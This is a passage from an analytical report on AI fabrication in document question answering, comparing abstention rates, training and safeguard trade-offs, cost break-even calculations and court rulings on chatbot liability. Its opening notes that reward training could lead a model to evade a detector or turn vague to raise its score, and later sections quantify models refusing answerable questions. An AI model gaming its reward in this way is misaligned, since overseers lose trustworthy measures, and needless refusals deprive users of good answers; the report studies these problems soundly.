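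A reward could also penalise each unsupported claim that a detector finds in a longer reply. Training would then tend to remove the claims the detector catches and leave the ones it misses. A model could also raise its score by becoming vague. The FACTS judges disqualify vague replies for this reason, and a training reward would need a similar rule.

### How much leading models differ in willingness to abstain

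Even the strongest models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult factual questions on which a wrong answer loses points and declining does not. The questions test memory and come without documents, so the rates can't predict how often a model invents answers about a document it is given.

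Artificial Analysis publishes current results on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. It defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, both 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, with 79% of its answers correct and a net score of 67 (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong). About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

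When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more than half the time, while the two Gemini versions almost always abstain. Such a large gap between leading models suggests that how often a model abstains depends heavily on how developers train it, and not only on its general ability. Fable 5.2 is still not worse overall, because it answers so many questions correctly.

A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small is unlikely to know many obscure facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

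Developers' positions can change quickly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) credited Anthropic's overall lead to its models' low hallucination rates. Fable 5.2 now leads because of its accuracy. The measure may explain part of the change, because a model that knows more gets only the hardest questions wrong, and Artificial Analysis has also removed many easy questions. Still, a buyer who chose Claude in 2025 for its caution could not assume that later versions were as cautious.

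### The price in declined questions

The tuned Llama 3.3 70B's rate of 5.4% is the lowest that any of these training experiments reached. Some models have lower rates on RIKER, but those tests compare finished models and don't measure how much a particular kind of training contributed. It is harder to tell how the tuning affected refusals of answerable questions, because Sekharan and colleagues report those refusals only before tuning. For the tuned model, they report total failures on answerable questions, which combine refusals with answers that don't match the reference wording. Over-abstention can be no higher than that total.

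| Model | Over-abstention before (%) | Highest possible over-abstention after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4 | 6.1 |

The two Llama models lost at most about four percentage points. gpt-oss-20b could have lost between zero and 17, so its 6.0% false-answer rate may be less impressive than it looks.

Wrong labels can also hide unnecessary refusals. The tuned 70B model answered only 270 of the questions labelled unanswerable, while the judge accepted 517 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to such questions. If the judge was right, the tuned model declined at least 247 questions that the passage did answer, and the benchmark scored those refusals as correct. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to copy the labels' mistakes. Its lower rate (5.4%, against Gemini's 11.3%) therefore doesn't show that it is better at detecting missing answers.

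Suppose an office asked 1,000 questions like SQuAD's, and 50 had no answer in the documents. If the labels are correct, fine-tuning the 70B model would cut false answers from about 14 to 3. It could also raise unnecessary refusals from about 23 to as many as 58.

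## How much do safeguards around the model catch?

An office that cannot retrain a model can still add safeguards around it, but most of those that researchers have measured remove only some of the fabrication, and many also block good answers. On the radiology reports, a vote among 13 models cut the average false-answer rate from about 17.5% to 13.5%. The strongest results come from narrow tasks. A system for planning gene insertions, which accepts numbers only from its own software, produced no fabricated numbers in 120 test runs, although some of its numbers could still be wrong.

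### Checking the evidence before answering

A system can check whether the evidence is sufficient before it lets the model answer, most simply by asking the model itself. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that could search Wikipedia. Half of the 1,188 questions were unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Without a safeguard, the models answered 49.8% of the unanswerable questions. When each model first had to judge whether the question was answerable, the rate fell to 38.5%. The share of answerable questions they got right fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

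In a comparison of nine models, search raised the share of correct answers from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it also raised the false-answer rate from 45.3% to 52.3%. Whether models abstained depended heavily on what the search found. The six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence pointed towards an answer, but on 89% to 99% when it all indicated that there was no answer.

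Xie and colleagues therefore added artificial documents indicating that questions had no answer, but abstention rose by less than four points, possibly because the search rarely ranked these documents highly. Office files also tend to lack such statements. For example, a lease without a pet clause rarely mentions that the clause is missing.

A separate program can do the checking instead. In Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban's *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a language model splits a scientific claim or question into conditions. A smaller model then estimates how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system abstains if its overall confidence is below a threshold. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that abstaining in this way substantially reduced errors among the answers the system still gave.

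But their confidence score can be high even when the evidence doesn't address every essential condition, because it uses only the one with the clearest evidence. For questions, a single supported condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none of the others. If someone asks whether a drug reduces deaths in children, and the evidence strongly supports a reduction in deaths but never mentions children, the system could answer "yes" with high confidence. Using the condition with the weakest evidence instead would stop this answer, but it would probably block more good answers too.

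### Telling the model to abstain

Instructions are cheaper than a separate check, and they worked about as well in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The table shows averages for the six models.

| Safeguard | Unanswerable questions answered (%) | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 71.4 |
| Instruction to consider abstaining | 39.8 | 69.9 |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 36.6 | 69.6 |
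| Answerability check before answering | 38.5 | 69.9 |

Even with the best of these, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The instruction cut the false-answer rate by 17 points for Llama 3.3 70B but by only three for OpenAI's o4-mini. It also reduced Llama's correct answers by more than five points. Many of the questions were ambiguous or concerned the future, so these rates are a rough guide to how models handle questions about a fixed set of documents.

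Instructions worked much better in *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which gave three models 40 tasks in planning gene insertions. Each task required six values that only specialised software could calculate, and the models had no such software. With an ordinary prompt, they made up between 97.1% and 100% of the 240 values. With an explicit instruction not to invent them, two models made up none and the third, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, made up five.

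The ordinary prompt required the models to fill in every field, much like the strict output formats that led GPT-5.2 to answer questions about missing charts. Removing that requirement probably explains part of the improvement. The task was unusually clear, because the models had no passage they could mistake for a source of the values. The sample was also small, since the 240 values came from only 40 replies per model. Even for the two models that made up none, up to about 7% of replies could still contain an invented value.

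The prompts in the radiology study already let models mark a question as unanswerable, and Sinha and McDonald then added worked examples. The last example was the question about gallbladder stones, with a note that the report did not mention the information. Including this example lowered the average false-answer rate from 17.1% to 14.3%, compared with a prompt containing only answerable examples, but raised the over-abstention rate from 10.5% to 14.2%.

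With the example, twelve of the 13 models declined more answerable questions, but only seven gave fewer false answers. Across all the models, the example removed 73 false answers and caused 18 new ones. Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55. The models also withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions. Three-quarters of these had been good, by the study's measure of overlap with the reference answer, so nearly three good answers were lost for each false one removed.

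The sum of the two error rates rose from 27.6% to 28.5%, so the example made the models more reluctant to answer but no better at recognising which questions had answers. Sinha and McDonald tried only one unanswerable example, and its note didn't explain why the bile duct stone was a tempting wrong answer. A better explanation might help.

### Forcing exact quotations

A model can misquote a document even when told to copy the text exactly. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe CHyD, a method that prevents this by limiting which tokens the model can choose. They designed it for work such as aircraft maintenance, where a changed word in a procedure could be dangerous.

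The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, a program compares the quotation so far with the supplied passages and sets to zero the probability of any token that would break an exact match. If the only date in the passages is "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "[August", it can continue with "2" but not with "15". It can also close the bracket at any point and write freely again.

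Signé and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on four sets of questions. With CHyD, 98.1% to 100% of the quotations were exact, compared with 37.1% to 96.4% when the same models were only instructed to put quotations in brackets. CHyD's few failures seem to have occurred when a model produced the bracket and the first letter as a single token, which did not trigger the restriction. On medical questions with passages averaging about 800 tokens, CHyD increased reply times from between 1.6 and 2.5 seconds to between 6.0 and 6.6 seconds.

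Restricting the models to exact quotations did not stop them from answering unanswerable questions. About a quarter of the questions in the aerospace set had no answer in the passage. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that models using CHyD answered between 43% and 70% of these. With four distracting passages added, they answered between 50% and 79%. Without the restriction, the rates were similar or slightly lower. Even a program that answered every question would have scored 0.86 on the combined measure that Signé and colleagues used. They call the models' ability to abstain strong because every model scored above 0.88.

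These questions come from SQuAD 2.0, so some of the false answers may be due to wrong labels. Others are probably phrases from the text that don't answer the question. For example, "Bald Eagle Protection Act" appears word for word in the paragraph about the whaling treaty, and CHyD would allow it as the treaty's name.

A quotation can also mislead because of the text around it. If a lease allows a dog "only with the landlord's written consent", a model could quote the permission and omit the condition. Nothing restricts the words outside the brackets, so a model could also correctly quote the date of an inspection but present it as the date when rent is due.

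Lawyers face the same problem with citations. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that, besides being real, a cited source must support the claim and apply in the relevant place and at the relevant date. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who cited a real Pennsylvania case for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the case contains no such rule.

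### Accepting only values from trusted tools

A program can trace the source of a number more easily than it can check the meaning of a sentence. In Ali and colleagues' system, each value comes in a record that names the tool that calculated it and the limits within which that tool is reliable. If a tool can't calculate a value, it returns "unknown". The software locks each record so that later steps can't change the source or delete a warning, but someone running their own code alongside it could get around the lock.

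When the three models used these tools on the same 40 tasks, none of them invented a value, but they left many fields without a number. The two larger models obtained a number for 54% and 59% of the required values, and the smallest for 20%. The maximum was 67%, because the tools could calculate only four of the six values.

Ali and colleagues emphasise that a number can be wrong even when its source is known. One of their tools scores how suitable each part of the genome is for inserting a gene. Its learned score placed *BMI1*, a gene that can drive severe leukaemia, in the top 0.1% of sites. The developers added a list of known dangerous sites to correct such errors. Without that list, a model could have copied the score exactly and still recommended a dangerous site.

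A contract system could use a similar rule and accept only figures it can trace to a place in the file. This would stop a model from inventing a rent, but the system could still report the rent from an outdated version of the lease.

### Filtering replies with a detector

After the model writes a reply, a detector can block it or send it to a person for review. Error rates from the RAGTruth test show how much this could help. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 replies contain a fabrication, and the system withholds every reply the detector flags.

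| Detector | Fabricated replies that get through | Clean replies withheld | Remaining replies with a fabrication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Perplexity Decider | 16 | 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 274 | 0.4 |

GPT-6 Sol would catch nearly all the fabrications but withhold more than a quarter of the clean replies. Perplexity Decider would withhold far fewer of them, but it catches 42% of replies with subtle errors, so it would let 29 through if all 50 fabricated replies contained only such errors.

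These detectors compare a reply with text the system already has. A legal citation is harder to check because the detector may first need to find the case. Liu and colleagues tested this with excerpts from court briefs, half of which they had altered to contain errors, and with AI-written statements of what cases had decided.

| Checker | Errors found (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
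| GPT-5 without search | 58.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4 | 40.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 62.8 | 76.1 |

With search, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the cases that did not support the stated point, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Many page numbers are available only in paid databases. Of 132 correct citations missing from a free case database, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66%. A firm that keeps its source documents in one place would avoid much of this difficulty.

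Most real briefs contain fewer errors than the test excerpts, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct. Checking also takes time. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps per excerpt and reached its 30-step limit on 30% of the excerpts, although a typical excerpt contained only two citations. The longest brief in Liu and colleagues' collection contains more than 1,000 citations.

### Asking other models

Sinha and McDonald also tested whether other models could prevent false answers. Their consensus gate keeps a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models also chose to answer the question, whatever their answers were. The researchers used half of the reports to choose the required number, measured the effect on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

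The gate lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point. Models that gave many false answers benefited most. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell by 14.4 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 9.9, while the nine models that benefited least improved by an average of about 1.5 points. The gate requires 13 model calls per question, which is a lot for the small gain it brings to the better models.

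Using a single second model is cheaper, but in the typical pair that Sinha and McDonald tested, it reduced false answers to unanswerable questions by only 4.9 points. If each model gave false answers to 17.5% of these questions and their errors were independent, both would do so on only 0.175 × 0.175, or 3.1%, a reduction of about 14 points. If the 4.9-point result comes from the prompts without worked examples, as the context suggests, the second model also answered about 72% of the questions that the first had falsely answered.

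Wrong labels could explain some of this overlap, because two good models will both answer a question that was wrongly labelled unanswerable. But if 7% of the labels were wrong, as in the check of SQuAD 2.0, and both models answered all of those questions, the second would still have repeated about half of the first model's real errors. If their errors were independent, it would have repeated only about a ninth. The errors probably overlap because the same passages mislead many models. The report on a bile duct stone, for example, contains a plausible wrong answer to a question about gallbladder stones.

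A second model also blocks good answers whenever it declines unnecessarily. The typical pair of models lost 0.013 on the study's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1. The consensus gate had no detectable effect on that score.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Many of these safeguards use a threshold, such as the confidence that a system must reach before it answers. Conformal methods set that threshold so as to limit the error rate. An office collects *n* test questions whose correct responses it knows and runs the system on them. For each possible threshold, it counts *k*, the number of false answers that would get through. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

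(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the highest acceptable rate. With 999 questions and a limit of 1%, *k* can be at most 9. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Confidence threshold | False answers that get through | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 310 |

The office would choose 0.8. The added 1 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which the next question also gets a false answer. If that question comes from the same source as the 999 test questions, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 questions, of which at most 10 get a false answer. The chance of a false answer to the next question is therefore at most 1%, averaged over the sets of test questions the office might have collected.

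This works even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then withholds more good answers. An office needs at least 99 test questions to guarantee an error rate of 1%, and 999 for 0.1%, even if the system makes no errors on them. The answer key also has to be reliable. If a judge model marks the test answers, the guarantee limits only the errors that the judge detects.

The guarantee can fail when the questions change. Suppose 50 of the 999 test questions were unanswerable and all 9 false answers came from those 50, a rate of 18%. If the office starts using files that leave a quarter of its questions unanswerable, the same model at the same threshold would give false answers to about 4.5% of all questions. The system would not warn the office that the rate had passed the 1% limit.

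PEN-STACK includes a conformal method with this weakness. For each site in the genome, one tool gives a range that should contain the true level of gene activity 90% of the time. On held-out data, the range contained the true level in 185 of 209 cases (88.5%), which is consistent with the target. But Ali and colleagues set the range using data from mouse cells, and they warn that the guarantee may not apply to human cells. The range is also 2.7 times as wide as the standard deviation of the values it predicts, so users learn little from it even when it is correct.

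### Legal research tools

Commercial legal research tools combine several safeguards, including search, instructions and citations. In an early test by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), although vendors had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. The count included answers that cited real sources that did not support them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives GPT-4's rate in the same study as 43%, so the tools did better than a general model but were still far from reliable.

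A newer Stanford paper, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tests accuracy more broadly, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Answering "yes" every time would have been correct for 50% of them.

| Tool | Accuracy (%) | Real provisions found (%) | Provisions wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 91 | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 29 | 97 |
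| STARA | 83 | 87 | 181 |

Westlaw AI found most of the real provisions but also reported hundreds that were not on the reference list. For example, it answered that Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, citing unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI made fewer such errors but missed 71% of the real provisions.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Some of the researchers helped develop STARA. Westlaw also limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other systems. When they found mistakes in the reference answers, they corrected the results only for STARA, whose accuracy rose to 92%.

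*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) directly measured unsupported claims in eight research systems, each combining a search program with a language model. The systems answered questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code. The table shows, for five of these systems, the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. BM25 is a search program that looks for matching words, and E5 is one that looks for passages with a similar meaning.

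| Search program and model | GDPR (%) | Civil code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| BM25 with Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 |
| E5 with Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 |

Changing only the search program raised GPT-5's hallucination rate on GDPR questions from 20.1% to 36.2%, so a buyer can't judge a product by its language model alone. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4 when both used the search program E5, perhaps because its answers were longer. With BM25, another search program, only 1.5% of GPT-5's individual claims about GDPR were hallucinated, but its answers averaged 18 claims.

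These rates may be unreliable. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, Das and colleagues report contradicted claims in 16.6% of answers but hallucinations of any kind in only 8.3%. Contradictions are supposed to be a subset of hallucinations, so the two figures can't both be right unless they come from comparing the answers with different texts.

In 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Alexi reports that its product was accurate on 80% of them, compared with 71% for the lawyers. All four products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), so the specialised tools had little overall advantage over ChatGPT. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the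 market leaders did not take part. The accuracy score also doesn't separate fabrication from other errors.

### Human reviewers

Many organisations rely on a person to catch whatever the software misses. The American Bar Association expects lawyers to verify everything an AI tool produces. Court records show that this check often fails. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also reports hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April.

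We can't tell from these cases what share of fabrications reviewers catch, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers remove before filing. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer, or citations that a model produced from memory. In some, the reviewer did not check at all, which is a different problem from checking carefully and missing an error.

Careful human checkers also make mistakes. The trained annotators in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* misjudged nearly a quarter of the sentences they checked. Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation mistakes in appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were in common use. Government lawyers spent over six months compiling the reference answers for the unemployment insurance test, but their list of ten states with self-employment programmes left out five others. The rise in STARA's accuracy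 from 83% to 92% implies that about 150 of its roughly 280 apparent errors were mistakes in the lawyers' list.

The amount of checking needed is also growing. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents, and the newer models included more citations per document than the older ones. They also cited less familiar cases than the earliest models did, and those cases take longer to verify.

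Software can make review easier by showing people where to look. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that some hallucinations will always occur, and proposes highlighting unsupported claims and omissions for reviewers. To measure how much this helps, researchers could plant fabrications in ordinary replies, give reviewers their usual amount of time, and count how many fabrications they find with and without the highlights.

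Highlighting could also lead reviewers to read only the replies that a detector flags, so they wouldn't catch the fabrications it misses. In the example with 1,000 replies, Perplexity Decider would miss 16 of the 50 fabricated ones, and those would reach the user unchecked.

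## Is it better to change the model or add safeguards?

Choosing a better model usually helps more than adding a safeguard, because it can reduce false answers without blocking good ones. A safeguard that checks the model's answers may still be worth adding, but with a better model it has fewer false answers to catch and still blocks good ones at about the same rate.

Roig argues for both changing the model and adding safeguards. He puts model choice first because false-answer rates in the March study differed by 77 percentage points between the best and worst models, a gap far larger than any change of temperature or hardware could close. But no model reached zero, so he also concludes that every production system needs safeguards against the remaining errors. That conclusion is a little too strong. Some newer models have rates well under 1% on the same test, and whether that calls for a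 safeguard depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

Changing the model and adding safeguards compete for money and staff time. Engineers who spend a month building a detector can't spend it comparing models, and a person who reviews flagged answers is an expense for as long as the system runs. But some safeguards take almost no money or time, such as allowing "not stated" as an answer in a form field, which removes one known cause of fabrication. Some organisations also have little choice of model. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own servers, for example, may be limited to open-weight models.

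### How many false answers remain

The number of false answers that reach users is

false answers remaining = questions × unanswerable share × false-answer rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an office asks 100,000 questions a year and its documents can't answer 10,000 of them. Model A gives false answers to 20% of those and model B to 5%, so A gives 2,000 false answers and B gives 500. A check that catches 70% of false answers would leave 600 from A and 150 from B.

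The check also makes mistakes. If both models answer the other 90,000 questions correctly and the check withholds 3% of those answers, the office loses 2,700 good answers. The check is worth using if

false answers caught × cost of a false answer > good answers withheld × cost of a withheld answer

On model A, the safeguard catches 1,400 false answers but withholds 2,700 good ones, so it is worth using only if a false answer does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a withheld good one (2,700 ÷ 1,400). On model B, it withholds the same number of good answers but catches only 350 false ones, which raises the threshold to 7.7 times.

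This assumes the check works equally well on both models. A better model may make subtler errors, which detectors tend to miss. The last column shows the result if the check catches only 40% of model B's false answers.

| | Model A, 70% caught | Model B, 70% caught | Model B, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers before the check | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| False answers caught | 1,400 | 350 | 200 |
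| False answers remaining | 600 | 150 | 300 |
| Good answers withheld | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Break-even cost ratio | 1.9 | 7.7 | 13.5 |

If staff look up each withheld answer by hand at a cost of $5, the check saves money on model A when a false answer costs more than about $10. On model B, that threshold is $39 if the check catches 70% of false answers and $68 if it catches 40%. A false answer might cost a help desk less than $10, but it would probably cost a law firm more than $68.

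The result also depends heavily on how often people ask unanswerable questions. If 1% of questions were unanswerable instead of 10%, the check would catch 35 of model B's 50 false answers and withhold 2,970 good ones, so it would break even only if a false answer did about 85 times as much harm as a withheld good one. An office could avoid much of this loss by running the check only on questions where a false answer would do serious harm, such as those about payments or deadlines.

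Sending flagged answers to a reviewer instead of withholding them saves the good answers but creates work. With model B and a catch rate of 70%, the reviewer would see 3,050 flagged answers a year, of which 89% would be false alarms. With so many false alarms, the reviewer may start to approve answers without reading them closely.

### What a better model is worth

In this example, switching from model A to model B leaves 500 false answers, while keeping A and adding the check leaves 600 and withholds 2,700 good answers. So the switch is better unless model B is much more expensive or declines many more questions.

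Switching from model A to model B prevents 1,500 false answers. If each one costs the office $10, model B is worth up to $15,000 more a year, or 15 cents a question. That is a realistic budget, since the models in Sánchez's data room cost between 6 and 40 cents per correct answer when they had only the relevant files. But if model B declines 3% more of the answerable questions than model A, the switch also loses 2,700 good answers. It is then worthwhile only if a false answer costs at least 1.8 times as much as a lost good one, almost the same break-even ratio as for adding the check to model A.

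Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, similarly compare models by putting a dollar price on each mistake, delay and abstention. On difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were more economical once a mistake cost more than one cent. They advise using the most powerful model available for any meaningful task, because errors will probably cost far more than running the model. But the most powerful model isn't always the one that fabricates least when working from documents. On Vectara's leaderboard, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro.

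An office can also use a cascade, where a small model answers most questions and passes the difficult ones to a larger model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small model decline a question instead of passing it on. Abstention rose by an average of 4.1%, while costs fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. This can work because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so the small model can often predict that the larger one would decline too. However, Zellinger and Thomson found that a single large model often did better than a cascade even when a mistake cost only ten cents.

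### Testing on an organisation's own documents

Published rates can narrow the choice of models, but they can't supply the numbers for the formula. Roig's headline rates, for instance, were measured at the temperature where each model did best, and he notes that users are unlikely to know that temperature without running their own tests.

A local test can start with a few hundred questions that people have asked. If there are no records of these, staff can write questions before they open the documents, as the physicians did for the radiology dataset. Two people then decide separately which questions the documents answer, and settle any disagreements. If 40 of 400 questions have no answer in the documents, the estimated unanswerable share is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 13%.

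Forty unanswerable questions are too few to measure a false-answer rate, so the testers need to add more. They can take an answerable question, delete the passage that answers it, and confirm that no other passage does. Some added questions should have a tempting wrong answer nearby, such as the deposit on a different lease. The additions make unanswerable questions more common in the test than in the office, so the testers should calculate the false-answer rate and the over-abstention rate separately, and then use the real share of 10% in the formula.

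The model should receive as much text as it will in normal use, through the same search program and with the same prompt and output format. Roig stresses length because a model can do well on short collections and much worse on long ones, as GLM 4.6 did.

The number of trap questions needed depends on the decision. If a model gives 15 false answers to 300 trap questions, its rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. That is enough to tell model B from model A. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 5% and 4% would take about 6,700 trap questions for each model. Rates can also vary by chance. In Roig's results, Qwen3 235B gave false answers to 24.01% of trap questions on one server and 21.63% on another with the same hardware, so a gap of two points in a test of that size is a poor reason to prefer one model. By the 3/*n* rule, a claim that the rate is below 0.1%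 needs about 3,000 trap questions without a false answer.

Testers should also measure the check on false answers the chosen model actually gives. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares five detectors by their F1 score, which combines the share of fabrications they catch with the share of their flags that are correct. All five scored above 0.8 on artificial fabrications but below 0.7 on errors models made in ordinary use. On texts of more than 5,000 characters, or about two pages, their scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower than on shorter ones. *RAGognizer* (2026) also reports that detectors such as LettuceDetect do well on the type of data they were trained on and worse on other types. A detector that catches 70% of fabrications in a vendor's tests could therefore easily catch only 40% in answers about a law firm's contracts.

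This catch rate is harder to measure when the model is good. Model B gives only 15 false answers to its 300 trap questions. If the check catches 10 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 38% to 88%, a range that includes both the optimistic and the pessimistic column of the table. Testers would need about 2,000 trap questions to collect 100 false answers from model B. An office that can't run that many should use the lower figure in its calculations.

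The office also has to repeat the test whenever the vendor replaces the model, because a newer version can perform worse, as GPT-5.2 did with missing charts.

### Which uses can tolerate the remaining errors

A low false-answer rate is tolerable when mistakes do little harm and the user will soon notice them. An employee might ask which contracts mention a certain supplier and then open the ones the model lists. A false answer would waste a few minutes. Model B would probably be good enough without any check, and a check that withheld 2,700 good answers would make the tool worse.

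In other work, such as a contract summary before a sale, a clinical note or a court filing, readers need to trace every claim to a source. Here the system should attach a passage to each claim and confirm that the passage exists, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim. That reviewer can check a sentence against one paragraph instead of rereading the whole file. The method fails for statements that something is absent, such as "the record mentions no allergies". No passage supports such a statement, so the reviewer has to search the record, and these statements can be among the most dangerous to get wrong.

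Neither remedy is enough when a single false answer could do irreversible harm before anyone could check it. Suppose a hospital let a model read patients' allergies from their files and release drugs without review. A check would have to catch more than 99.8% of model B's 500 false answers a year to bring the expected number below one. GPT-6 Luna came closest to that rate in the RAGTruth test, but it also flagged most of the clean replies. Even with a good enough check, the hospital would need to test about 300,000 realistic questions without a failure to show that fewer than one in 100,000 gets a false answer. It would do better to have ordinary software read allergies from a structured field and a pharmacist confirm them. A language model could still help the pharmacist find the relevant pages.

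### Who is liable for a fabricated answer?

The break-even calculation assumes that whoever runs the system pays for its false answers. But false answers often harm a customer or a stranger they describe, and liability law determines how much of that harm the company has to pay for. Several recent rulings in Germany and Canada have held companies responsible for what their systems tell the public. A Chinese court was more lenient towards a provider that had taken precautions.

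The German case closest to document question answering concerns a beauty clinic's chatbot. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company Aesthetify after the chatbot said that its two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again, the chatbot gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The clinic's website had never described the two men as specialists, although at some point it had advertised other doctors who were specialists. According to the company, an outside firm had built the chatbot and given it only the website's text and lists of common questions.

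The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify in May 2026. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control, not as a third party, citing how easily the company had fixed the problem after the complaint. Aesthetify had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the word. The court reasoned that the company should have taken these steps before launch, even under the narrower duty of care Aesthetify argued for, because patients were obviously likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the law is especially strict about health care.

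Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the answer. The judges replied that many consumers trust machines more than people, and that the company would hardly have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They ordered the company to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation, and to pay the association €260 in costs. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision is not final because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

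Later that month, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had associated two publishing companies with subscription traps and with other firms that had bad reputations. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source listed didn't mention the publishers. The court therefore treated the claims as Google's own statements and granted an interim injunction against most of them.

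Google argued that the links let readers check the summary. The court rejected this because the summary was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to look further. It also found that Google could have compared the summary with the pages it drew on. The court did not decide whether Google has to do so before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't made the comparison. By this reasoning, citations may help a careful reader find a fabrication, but they don't protect the company that published it. Google plans to appeal, according to ORF Middle East.

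Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The claims differed from those in Munich, so the two decisions don't conflict directly, but the courts disagree about whose statement a summary is. Grünecker, a law firm, favours the Berlin approach and warns that wider liability could make providers too restrictive, which in this report's terms means withholding more good answers. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the Munich ruling because they think AI companies need to be held accountable. Their case seems stronger when a summary makes a claim that none of its sources contain, because the person harmed has no other author to sue.

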